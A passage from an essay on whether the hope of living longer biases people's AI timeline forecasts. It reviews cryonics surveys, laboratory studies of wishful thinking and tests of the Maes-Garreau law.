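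The recruitment argument depends on what a new member would have done otherwise. Suppose she has 40 years left, cares only about herself and gives revival a 17.5% chance. If she would have worked on AI anyway, cryonics lengthens the time she wants to wait from nine years to 11. If the cryonics pitch brought her into the field and she takes a job that would have gone to an altruist who wants to wait 39 years, the job goes to someone much less patient, who wants to wait only 11. So the commenter's conclusion could be right even though the original argument for it was wrong.

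The pitch may not bring in many people. Yudkowsky found that most of the young cryonicists had needed no persuading. They had come across the idea in a film or on the radio and looked up a provider. The former Alcor employee thought 90–95% of the people they met never got past the first obstacle, which was usually belief in an afterlife. If arguments for cryonics persuade almost nobody, they recruit few selfish people, though they might still interest some readers in AI.

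Some effective altruists have wondered whether the wish to live also affects how people justify joining. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said he had met people who argued that cryonics is, or may be, a good use of altruistic money. Some of them had paid for a contract, but only ever for themselves. He thought they had acted from self-interest and found the altruistic reason afterwards. Others answered that cryonicists had paid to preserve people who couldn't afford it, and had donated to research that would benefit others too. Another participant had never heard members say that the money came from their charity budget. Checking whom people pay to preserve is a fair test for motivated reasoning, because people following an impartial argument shouldn't keep choosing themselves, but the evidence here comes from one person's acquaintances.

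Joining may also change what people believe about AI. A participant in the same discussion reported that some members felt they thought more clearly about the future because they feared death less and no longer had to convince themselves that the singularity would come in their lifetime. If they are right, membership removes a reason for wishful thinking about dates. But members have also paid for something that works only if revival becomes possible, which gives them a reason to believe that the technology will come and that AI will go well. They don't especially need it to come soon, as long as their provider survives. The 2023 survey gives little support to the idea that membership encourages this kind of optimism, since members were less optimistic than people who kept putting off joining.

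Yudkowsky suspects that people who quickly accept one unusual argument are more likely than average to accept another, and his examples include cryonics and the intelligence explosion. If he is right, cryonics members may give earlier dates for AGI because the same sort of person accepts both ideas, even if no wish influences their judgment.

### What survey data would have to contain

LessWrong asked its readers about cryonics in 2016 and 2023, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the AI timelines of cryonics members and non-members. A simple comparison would reveal little about how membership affects timelines, because timelines also affect whether people join. Someone who expects medicine to stop ageing within a few years has little reason to sign up.

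A LessWrong user wrote a program to weigh the costs and benefits of joining, and ran it for a 30-year-old with an assumed 5% chance of revival. If medicine stops people from ageing by 2030, the contract is never worth the money. If that happens in 2040, the contract becomes worth buying when the person is in their early forties. If it happens in 2050, joining now is already worthwhile, though waiting 13 years is better. People who expect AGI late therefore have more reason to join, so members would give later dates than non-members even if joining had no effect on anyone's judgment. The same difference would appear if joining led people to predict later dates by removing a reason to hope for AGI soon.

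Other participants in that discussion noted that early AGI can also favor cryonics, because it shortens the time a provider has to stay in business. That helps someone who is going to die tomorrow. A high probability of catastrophe makes cryonics less attractive whenever AGI arrives, since an AI that killed everyone would not spare the people in storage. But a high risk also makes saving for retirement less attractive, which leaves some people with money to spend on a cryonics contract.

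A useful survey would record each person's expected and preferred dates separately, along with their age, their probability of catastrophe and their estimated chance of revival. It would cover the same people before and after they joined, to separate the effect of membership from the traits of people who choose it. It would also need a large sample, because with only 47 members or near-members, as in the 2016 survey, a two-year difference in preferred dates would be hard to detect among answers that range over decades.

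Giving memberships away at random would be better still, because the winners and losers would differ only by luck. At least one lottery has offered an Alcor membership as its prize, according to a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, but it wasn't run as an experiment and the winner never completed the sign-up.

### Preservation as an alternative to speed

According to a LessWrong user who collected examples, Yudkowsky now tells people who want AGI quickly so that they can live forever that they would do better to sign up for cryonics. In 2026 the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston proposed something similar for society as a whole. Amodei had written in August that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. Zeleznikow-Johnston grants that such a prospect can make large risks look acceptable, but argues that this changes if doctors can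 preserve dying people's brains with chemicals and cold until medicine can restore them. He argues that this would give society more time to make AI safe.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely it is that a well-preserved brain retains its long-term memories, and the median answer was 40%. They also asked doctors whether a preserved patient could ever be revived, and the typical answer was 25%. Neither figure is the c of the waiting-time model. The neuroscientists' answer concerns only whether the memories are still there, and both questions assume good preservation, which someone who dies suddenly and far from a provider won't get. On the other hand, c assumes that AI has gone well, and he finds it odd to think that superintelligence could reverse ageing but do nothing with a well-preserved brain. If c is 25%, preservation would justify about three more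 years of waiting for a person with 40 years left.

For society, the effect depends on how many people join, and a LessWrong commenter put the worldwide total at only a few thousand. If a tenth of humanity joined, each with a 25% chance of revival, the average chance across everyone would be 2.5%, which would lengthen the best wait by about three months. In the discussion of his timing paper, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would make a later launch better for people now alive, but he called the social obstacles formidable. He thinks there is a somewhat decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, but almost nobody has used it. He suggests that having to drop out of the society they know is part of what puts people off.

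A LessWrong commenter who favours faster AI gave a moral version of the same objection. He cares about nearly everyone on Earth and can't persuade them all to sign up. Even if he could, they would still grow old and ill before they died, and AI might spare them that. He therefore supports both cryonics and faster AI. Another commenter, who thinks a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, agreed that cryonics hardly changes the overall balance. But he added that very cheap preservation might save lives at about a twentieth of the present cost. If so, someone who wants to save lives might do better to fund it than to speed up AI.

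Medicine that slows ageing would reduce the pressure for speed and, unlike cryonics, would not require people to die first. In the simplified model, doubling a person's remaining years from 40 to 80 raises the best wait from nine years to 15. Cryonics would need to offer about a 40% chance of revival to have the same effect. Bostrom expects people to accept longevity treatments more readily than cryonics, but notes that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments would not reach most of the world. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also thinks that a longer life is less of a reason to wait if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end it. He believes a person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people were safe both individually and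 collectively.

All this would slow AI down only if fear of death helps drive its development. One LessWrong author thinks it does, and suggests curing ageing first so that the people building AI no longer feel they have nothing to lose. A reader replied that there was no evidence for this motive. The author admitted to speculating, but said evidence was hard to get because people don't talk openly about wanting to live forever. The author's example was Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and, by the author's account, tells journalists that he only wants to add ten healthy years to people's lives, but has signed up with Nectome, a brain-preservation company.

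Zeleznikow-Johnston himself doubts that fear of death is the main motive. He points out that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are middle-aged and can expect to live for decades more. He finds money and power more plausible motives. He thinks saving the dying still matters as a public justification because it sounds better than wanting to control the most powerful technology ever built. If he is right, better preservation would weaken their public case for speed but leave their private motives mostly unchanged.

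## Experiments on whether wanting an outcome changes its forecast

Psychologists and economists can give randomly chosen people a reason to want a particular outcome, usually by promising them money if it occurs. These desires are weaker than a forecaster's wish to live, which no experiment can remove to see whether her AI timeline changes. Without random assignment, the results are hard to interpret. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but some voters may have come to prefer the candidate who looked likely to win.

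The election figures come from Krizan and Windschitl (2007). *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* reports their search for every experiment that had varied what people wanted while leaving them no control over the outcome. They found only 17 reports, most of them about games of chance. They thought the evidence for motivated cognition in general was strong, but much of it concerned judgments nobody would check, such as how people rate their own character. Forecasters know that events may prove them wrong, which might restrain wishful thinking.

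### Predictions and probabilities

In 1951 the psychologist Marks told children how many picture cards were in a pack, then asked whether they expected to draw one. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was smaller in a 1953 repeat with undergraduates, who predicted a marked card 61% of the time when it won points and 48% of the time when it lost them.

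Krizan and Windschitl pooled 12 later samples of this kind, with 841 people, and found that a payoff roughly doubled the odds of predicting an outcome (odds ratio 2.26). At that odds ratio, if 40% of people predict a card that would cost them money, about 60% predict it when it would pay them.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked for a probability instead of a prediction. Across nine samples with 286 people, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by only 0.01 standard deviations. *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports the best-known failures to find the effect. Participants saw a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and judged how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. In four experiments, people gave no higher probability when the colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

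People can work out a probability from the proportion of colored beads in a jar, so their wishes have little influence on it. But when they predict which color will be drawn and half the beads are red, "red" and "blue" are equally good answers, and they may as well name the one they want. The effect of wishes on predictions seemed largest when the odds were even, though the difference between odds was not statistically significant. In later experiments, people watched most of a close basketball game or endurance race and then either predicted the winner or judged who was likelier to win. Their preferences affected predictions more than judgments of likelihood, even when both questions allowed only two answers.

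Someone who wants AGI by 2040 and puts the chance of it at 50% could therefore say "yes" when a friend asks whether it will arrive by then. Her wish would have influenced her answer, and perhaps her plans, but not her estimate.

Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on sports, contests and markets, where nobody can calculate the odds. The five with usable figures gave a small average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and their results were inconsistent. Bar-Hillel and Budescu had people read stories about two rivals, such as firms competing for a contract. Asking readers to imagine that they owned shares in one firm did not change their forecasts. Readers who were promised a ticket in a $75 lottery if a given side won rated that side's chances slightly higher. A similar promise about movements in the Dow Jones index had no effect, possibly because the researchers also offered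 $20 for the most accurate answer. In another laboratory, people assigned to arbitrary darts teams rated their own side's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did.

Even when people who want an outcome rate it as likelier, wanting it may not be the cause. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. These people gave the team a higher chance of winning than people who would be paid if its opponent won. But the researchers found a similar difference when they drew attention to one team without paying anyone for its victory. Thinking about an outcome may be enough to make it seem likelier. If so, someone who reads about imminent AGI every day could come to expect it whether she hopes for it or dreads it.

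### Farmers and bakers

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students a series of price charts, adapted from real share prices and relabelled as wheat, and asked them to predict the price on day 100. In half the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups also got a bonus for accuracy. Mayraz designed the task to be uncertain while giving both groups the same information and the same reason to pay attention.

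The farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. If the two groups were equally biased, each was off by about £226, or just under 2% of the range. The £452 figure leaves out 13 students who admitted that they hadn't always reported their best guess. Including them lowers the difference to £390. Hedging by some students could explain the drop, since a cautious farmer can insure herself by predicting a low price and collecting the bonus if the price is low.

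The more confident half of the students showed a difference of £628 and the less confident half £276. Students who thought markets were predictable also showed more bias than those who didn't, though neither comparison was statistically significant. If students had simply written down the number they liked because they thought the task was impossible, we would expect the least confident to be the most biased.

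I trust the finding less because Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez reported in 2022 that they couldn't replicate it and found apparent pessimism instead.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) report the failed replication in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. They suspected that researchers had been studying the wrong kind of wish. Most laboratory experiments offered people a chance to win something, but the best-known examples from ordinary life involve something people dread, as when those at risk of a serious disease remain optimistic about their health.

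### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann and colleagues therefore threatened people with electric shocks. In their first experiment, 60 volunteers set the shock to a strength they found painful. A striped pattern then flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could win money for answering correctly, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

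The researchers measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy in identifying threatening patterns from their accuracy in identifying safe ones. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and varied the visual task.

| Outcome at stake | Task | People | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One tilted pattern | 60 | 4.1 |
| Loss of money | One tilted pattern | 221 | 16.5 |
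| Loss of money | Eight tilted patterns in a row | 426 | 4.3 |
| Loss of money | Majority colour among 100 dots | 407 | 8.5 |
| Money framed as a loss | One tilted pattern | 300 | About 14 |
| The same money framed as a gain | One tilted pattern | 300 | About −5 |

The threat shifted people's answers towards the safe one, rather than simply making people careless out of fear. When the researchers removed the threat, accuracy was between the levels for safe and threatening patterns. The effect also remained after they excluded people who wrongly thought their answers caused the losses.

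The last two rows matter most for hopes about AI. Everyone in that experiment could expect to end up with £8, but one group started with £16 and lost some of it, while the other started with nothing and gained. The group that started with £16 showed wishful thinking, but the other was slightly pessimistic, perhaps because some people hedged by betting against the outcome they wanted.

Someone who hopes AGI will cure ageing could see its timing as a possible loss or a possible gain. If she thinks her parents will die if AGI comes late, she resembles the people who stood to lose money. She is more like those who stood to gain it if she sees extra centuries as a bonus on top of a normal life, and in that case these experiments give little reason to expect her to be optimistic. Two people with identical financial and medical interests in an early date could therefore be biased to different degrees.

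The shocks are the closest of these threats to a fear of death, and they produced the smallest effect. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people who answer an advertisement mentioning electric shocks may be unusually relaxed about them. Psychologists have also reminded people of death directly, usually by having them write about it. The best-known of these experiments measured how strongly people then defended their country or culture, rather than how they made forecasts. Many Labs 4, a large replication across many laboratories, failed to find that the reminders strengthened this defense.

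### What money and ambiguity did

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade the comfort of a false belief against its cost. It predicts that wishful thinking, W, will be

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

Here σ is how much a person suffers from anticipating something bad, q is the chance that the bad event follows a threatening pattern, and Z is how bad the event is. M is the reward for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of deceiving oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. So we would expect people to deceive themselves more when the threat is worse, and less when the reward for accuracy is larger or the evidence is clearer.

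Only the prediction about clear evidence held up in all four experiments that tested it. With the shocks, for example, wishful thinking was about 2 percentage points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on their bias. In three experiments, raising the accuracy bonus, in one case from 5p to £10, also had no statistically significant effect on bias. People took longer and said they concentrated harder for the larger bonus, but they became no more accurate.

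The dot task was different because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. People who always counted showed little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. Among people who sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced the bias. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that people deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, rather than weighing the comfort of a belief against what they lose by holding it, and that money helps only if it leads them to get better evidence.

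Mayraz had also found no sign that larger accuracy bonuses reduced bias. If students had been trading comfort against accuracy, multiplying the bonus by five should have cut their bias to a fifth. Instead the difference between farmers' and bakers' forecasts was £298 with a £1 bonus, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5, an increase that could easily be chance. Uncertainty did matter, as the difference was £635 for the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 for the others. Krizan and Windschitl pooled the card-game studies and also found that accuracy incentives made little difference, though they had too few studies to rule out an effect.

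People may also treat their feelings as evidence. Melnikoff and Strohminger ran five experiments, published in 2024, and attributed wishful changes of belief to gaps between how people had expected to feel and how they felt. They argued that someone could treat those gaps as information and still follow the rules of probability. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) found that the results of the first three experiments held when they restored participants who had failed attention checks. They could reproduce only part of the fifth experiment, and the data for the fourth were missing.

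### Football fans and litigants

Laboratory tasks last about an hour, and people might learn from experience if they had longer. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed American football fans through a season as they predicted their teams' results. The researchers suspected that experience might teach people to tell good prospects from bad but also give them more ways to justify hope. The fans had a financial incentive to be accurate and learned the scores every week, but they were as optimistic about their own teams after four months as after four weeks. Simmons and Massey later found that even a $50 reward for accuracy didn't correct fans' optimism.

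The researchers could not randomly assign people to support a football team, so they compared forecasts across matches and levels of preference. This design is weaker than random assignment, but a fan's attachment is much closer to a personal stake in AI than a promise of a few pounds is.

Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues gave people the file of a lawsuit, assigned them to be the plaintiff or the defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted significantly larger awards than defendants did, even though both earned money for accuracy. The disagreement stopped some pairs from reaching a settlement that would have left both better off.

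Mayraz notes that wishful thinking may not be the cause. People preparing to argue a case may look mainly for points that favor their side, then base their prediction on what they remember. One of the lawsuit experiments supports this explanation. When people learned their role only after reading the file, 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they knew it beforehand.

This explanation is as worrying for AI forecasting as wishful thinking is. Someone who has spent years arguing in public that AGI is near, or that it is far off, has read much of the evidence as an advocate, which could skew her forecast even if she has no feelings about when AGI arrives.

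### Whether intelligence protects people

Rationalists and effective altruists are often highly educated, and many have read about cognitive biases, but neither education nor knowledge of biases seems to reliably prevent wishful thinking. Mayraz's participants were Oxford students. Investment managers also tend to expect what they hope for, although the evidence about them is only correlational.

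People generally think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) asked students to rate how prone they and other people were to several well-known errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Students with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, although the high scorers may have been right to think themselves less biased. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found it to be distinct from intelligence, so the evidence that intelligence doesn't reduce the blind spot is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges it.

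Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested whether skill with numbers makes motivated cognition worse, an idea they called motivated numeracy. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results from a skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The right comparison is between proportions, and only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users. Many people instead see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works.

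People who were good with numbers solved this problem more often. The researchers then gave other people the same figures, relabelled as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. This time, politics affected people's answers, especially among the more numerate. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. A plausible explanation is that people accepted the easy, wrong reading when it suited them, and only the numerate could find the flaw when it didn't.

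A later preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that the bias grew with numeracy, and neither did a study by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) of a large probability sample of Americans. The safer reading is that numerical skill doesn't make people immune to motivated cognition, but doesn't make them more prone to it either. These experiments were also about loyalty to a political side, which is more like the pull of a community's shared view on timelines than like a wish to survive.

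People differ in how prone they are to wishful thinking. In the experiments of Engelmann and colleagues, people who showed more of it in one half of the rounds tended to show more in the other half, with a correlation of about 0.5. Most people were wishful to some degree, but some consistently leaned the other way. The average effect and a person's IQ are therefore poor guides to whether a particular forecaster is biased.

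### How fear can produce pessimism or avoidance

Some people prepare for bad news by expecting it. In experiments that Krizan and Windschitl describe, students were more pessimistic about a medical test when researchers called the (fictitious) condition severe than when they called it mild. Students short of money were more pessimistic than others about receiving an extra university bill. Expecting the worst spares people from disappointment, and they do it more as the time to learn the outcome approaches. A woman who badly wants AGI to save her father might insist that it won't come in time, to protect herself from disappointment.

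Wanting an outcome can also make people dwell on it, including the obstacles to it. In one experiment, Krizan and Windschitl paired people into teams for a quiz and paid them more if their teammate won. People overrated their teammate's chances on easy topics such as fast-food chains and underrated them on hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about what their teammate knew and too little about the opponent, who would find baroque music just as hard. Someone who longs for AGI and thinks constantly about the unsolved problems might be too pessimistic about timelines for the same reason.

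De Molière and Harris (2016) couldn't reproduce the results of *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010), and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. Vosgerau had proposed that having a stake in an outcome makes people tense, and that they mistake this tension for a sign that the outcome is likely, whether they want it or fear it. This theory would explain why both enthusiasts and pessimists might expect AGI soon.

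Frightened people can also avoid learning the truth. Engelmann and colleagues cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, many of whom stay optimistic and are reluctant to take the genetic test. If a comforting belief depends on ambiguity, avoiding clear evidence protects it. People interested in AI might do this by refusing to give a date or never trying the newest models. Surveys of timelines would miss many of them, since they are the least likely to answer.

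### From minutes to decades

None of these experiments tested forecasts about AI, and the typical effect is modest. Suppose people's median dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 15 years. If wanting an outcome had the average effect found in Krizan and Windschitl's contests, 0.2 standard deviations, people who want AGI early would expect it three years sooner than otherwise identical people who want it late. That would be enough to change some career plans, but it is much smaller than the disagreements among forecasters.

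AI timelines are more ambiguous than almost anything tested in the laboratory, which should make the bias larger. In the model that best fits Mayraz's results, the bias grows with the variance of a person's uncertainty. If a forecaster's hopes move her date by one year when her uncertainty has a standard deviation of five years, they would move it by four years if the standard deviation were ten. This is only a rough guide, because real timelines have long tails and few people gain the same amount from each year of earlier arrival. But it suggests that wishes should distort forecasts of superintelligence much more than forecasts of next year's benchmark scores.

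Slow feedback probably worsens wishful thinking too. Drobner (2022) gave people imperfect information about how they had ranked on a test. Those who expected to learn their true rank soon weighed good and bad news about equally, while those who didn't expect to learn it gave more weight to good news. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced his results from the original data. Anyone who predicts AGI for 2060 is in the second group's position, because they may not live to learn whether they were right.

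The size of the stake is the hardest part to extrapolate. A life is worth vastly more than £5, but the bias may not be vastly greater. Engelmann and colleagues found no clear increase when they multiplied the loss by 50, and Mayraz had too few sessions with lower stakes to tell. If people already deceive themselves as far as the evidence allows, a stronger wish can't bias them much more. But it could still lead them to spend years looking for evidence for what they want to believe, which an hour-long experiment can't measure.

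Some evidence about longer periods comes from investors. In *Optimism Shifting*, Cassella, Dim and Karimli (2024) studied forecasts on a website where people predict how shares will perform and choose the period each forecast covers. After bad news, optimists tended to stay optimistic but about a longer period, and their later forecasts did much worse as a result. An AI forecaster who expected AGI by 2030 and now says 2035 may be doing the same, or she may be responding correctly to slower progress than she expected, so a single postponement is weak evidence of bias.

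Biases can also spread between people. *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* (Seybert, 2009) reports experiments with small financial markets in which people bet more heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took the heavy bets as a sign of good information and changed their own beliefs, so trading made wishful thinking worse. In a close community, when someone drops out of a degree or stops saving for a pension because she expects AGI soon, friends who respect her might likewise assume she has good information. Their inference could be reasonable and still lead them to share her bias.

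## Do predicted AI dates fall within the predictor's lifetime?

Older people generally have more to gain from early AI. If the hope of living to see it biases forecasts, the bias should show up in records of predictions and the predictors' ages when they made them.

### How the law got its name

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, now usually called uploading. They expected a superhuman AI to work out how, so they thought they only had to live until someone built one. Maes gave a talk about this in Austria in 1993, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Describing the talk in a later book, her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote that she had collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find, and that each predicted date matched the year the predictor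 would turn 70.

Maes didn't write up the talk or keep her data, so nobody can check how old the predictors were. If most of them were about 45 and thought uploading was about 25 years away, their dates would have matched their 70th birthdays without any wishful thinking. The match would be much more suspicious if a 35-year-old had predicted uploading in 35 years and a 60-year-old had predicted it in ten.

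The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope while reporting on believers in the singularity for his 2005 book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that people tend to expect any technology that seems achievable to arrive within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, combined the two observations in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He defined the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He proposed as a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall on or before that date.

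Kelly and a researcher gathered all the predictions of the singularity they could find, along with the predictors' birth dates. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. Most people die younger than that, so the true share is probably below half.

Kelly also thought people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place whatever they can imagine before then. If he is right, even a perfect match between predictions and lifespans wouldn't prove wishful thinking.

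### A reader's own date

One LessWrong reader found Kelly's essay perhaps the most disturbing they had read about bias. While reading it, they realised that their own predicted date for uploading was close to the end of their expected life, estimated from family history. But the date didn't fit the law, because it was 10 or 20 years after their expected death, and a wish to be saved should have put it before.

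Another reader called Kelly's data "just terrible quality" and reviewed the entries they knew about. Kelly listed Bostrom as predicting a singularity in 2004, though Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole 21st century and beyond. Kelly gave 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years. He used 2045 for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Kurzweil expected life-extending technology in the decade before that, which is the date that matters to someone trying to stay alive. The list also left out several well-known people, including Stephen Hawking and Douglas Hofstadter, who expected superintelligent AI long after their own deaths.

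Kelly's date for Yudkowsky was 2005, the low end of a range that Yudkowsky had since disavowed. Someone else in the discussion found an old passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that he did not "project" when the singularity would happen but had a "target date", which he would like to be 2005. If Kelly's figure came from there, he had recorded a preferred date as an expected one. If a chart mixes preferred and expected dates, people will seem to predict what they want even if none of them do.

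### Two versions of the law

Maes reported a pattern that fits a strict version of the claim, in which predicted AI dates cluster at the end of the predictor's life. Kelly's wording gives a loose version, in which the dates only have to come before the predictor dies.

Suppose three people, aged 25, 48 and 60, differ only in age. All three expect to live to 80 and have the same unbiased estimate that AGI is 30 years away. The 25-year-old would be 55 when it arrived, 25 years before she expects to die, so her forecast satisfies the loose version but not the strict one. The 48-year-old would be 78, so her forecast satisfies both. The 60-year-old would be 90, so his forecast satisfies neither.

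The next table extends the example to 50 people, one of each age from 25 to 74, who all expect to live to 80 and share the same unbiased estimate. In the strict version, a date counts if it falls within five years before or after the person's expected death.

| Shared estimate of time to AGI | Satisfy the loose version | Satisfy the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10% | 22% |
| 30 years | 50% | 22% |
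| 20 years | 70% | 22% |
| 10 years | 90% | 20% |
| 5 years | 100% | 10% |

The loose version mostly measures how soon people expect AGI. When they expect AGI in 30 years, half of this unbiased group satisfies the loose version, the same share that Kelly reported.

Wishful thinking could explain even the strict version, although someone who wants to be saved would presumably want it to happen next year rather than at the last minute. On Kunda's account, people move their beliefs only as far as they can make a plausible case. A man who expects to die in 2060, and whose honest estimate for AGI is 2070, might talk himself into 2058 and stop there. If his honest estimate were 2040, he would have no need to change it. So wishful thinking should produce a surplus of predicted dates just before the predictors' deaths and a shortage just after, while dates well before their deaths would look normal.

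### Armstrong and Sotala's test

The best-known test of the law is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, also at the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

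Few of the 95 predictions were a single year with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each to one date. He took the middle of a range, the year someone assigned a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. Some cases needed judgment, such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

Sotala first tested the loose version. He had 65 predictions for which he either knew the predictor's age or could tell that the predictor would be dead by the date given. He assumed that everyone lived to 80 and found that 31 of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 27 after it.

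To test the strict version of the law, Armstrong calculated the gap between each predicted date and the predictor's expected death. A gap of zero would fit the law perfectly. In his 2012 LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions*, which used one prediction from each of 37 people, six of the gaps (16%) were within five years of zero. In the published paper, 12 of 55 (22%) were that close. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the law.

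They didn't say what percentage they would have expected if the law were false. One reader suggested estimating this by pairing the predictions with the ages at random. The table above gives a rough answer, since an unbiased group would also produce 22% if its ages were evenly spread and its estimates were anywhere from 20 to 50 years. The real ages were surely less evenly spread, but the comparison supports their conclusion.

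Sotala also published the 37 gaps between the predicted AI dates and the predictors' expected deaths. Wishful thinking should produce a surplus of predictions shortly before death and a shortage shortly after it. Seven predictions fell in the ten years before the predictor's expected death, two in the year itself, five in the next ten years and four in the ten after that. There may be a slight surplus before death, but there is no sign of a shortage after it. The numbers are so small that moving one or two predictions would change this result.

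The predictions did cluster around 20 years from when they were made. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. One proposed explanation is that a date 20 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant but won't embarrass her before she retires. If people of every age say "about 20 years", the dates given by anyone under 60 will fall within their expected lifetime, however little they think about death.

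### What a correlation near zero can rule out

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports a simpler check on a later version of the same dataset. It found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation means age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits.

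This is good evidence against a strong effect but little evidence against a weak one. If the calculation used about 65 predictions, as Sotala's first count did, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.23. At −0.26, if the ages had a standard deviation of 15 years and the waiting times had one of 30 years, a person ten years older would expect AI about five years sooner, which is a substantial bias.

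The experiments on sports, contests and markets found an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If older and younger forecasters differed by that much, the correlation with age would be about −0.1, and a study would need almost 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A few dozen old predictions are too few to reliably detect a bias of that size.

AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for uploading and the singularity, since either could save a person's life fairly directly, while human-level AI might not. That would reconcile Maes's observation with the later data. But many people who forecast human-level AI expect it to lead quickly to new medicine, so they have much the same personal stake as Maes's colleagues did.

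The tests also differ in how long they assume people live. Maes used 70 years, Sotala 80 and Kelly 100. Alan Turing, who was born in 1912, predicted in 1950 that machines would do well at his imitation game by about 2000, when he would have been 88. That date falls within his lifetime on Kelly's assumption but not on the other two. A forecaster who expects medicine to extend her life could expect to be alive for almost any date she predicts, so researchers should ask people how long they expect to live instead of assuming a number.

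### Who makes predictions, and when

All these collections consist mainly of predictions that people chose to make in public. Someone who thinks AI is 150 years away has little reason to announce it, so the sample leans towards dates within a lifetime. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* suggested separating these volunteered predictions from answers to surveys, where the researcher picks whom to ask. The collection also has no predictions from before the 1990s that put AI more than 50 years ahead, partly because sceptics at the time tended to say that AI was impossible and so gave no date to include in the analysis.

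Older and younger predictors also differ in experience. According to the reader who criticised Kelly's data, many people who lived through the AI boom and bust of the 1980s moved their estimates later, while young people who choose to work on AGI tend to think it is close. These effects would make older people's dates later than younger people's. If wishful thinking made them earlier by about as much, the correlation between age and predicted date would be near zero.

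People may lose hope as they age. An older LessWrong user predicted that younger ones would be disappointed in their forties and fifties, when they realised that no technology was coming to rescue them. Another user asked why, in that case, people of that age don't start predicting AI centuries from now. The Maes-Garreau law and this opposite pattern, in which people predict later dates as they lose hope, can't both describe the typical person, but each might describe some people.

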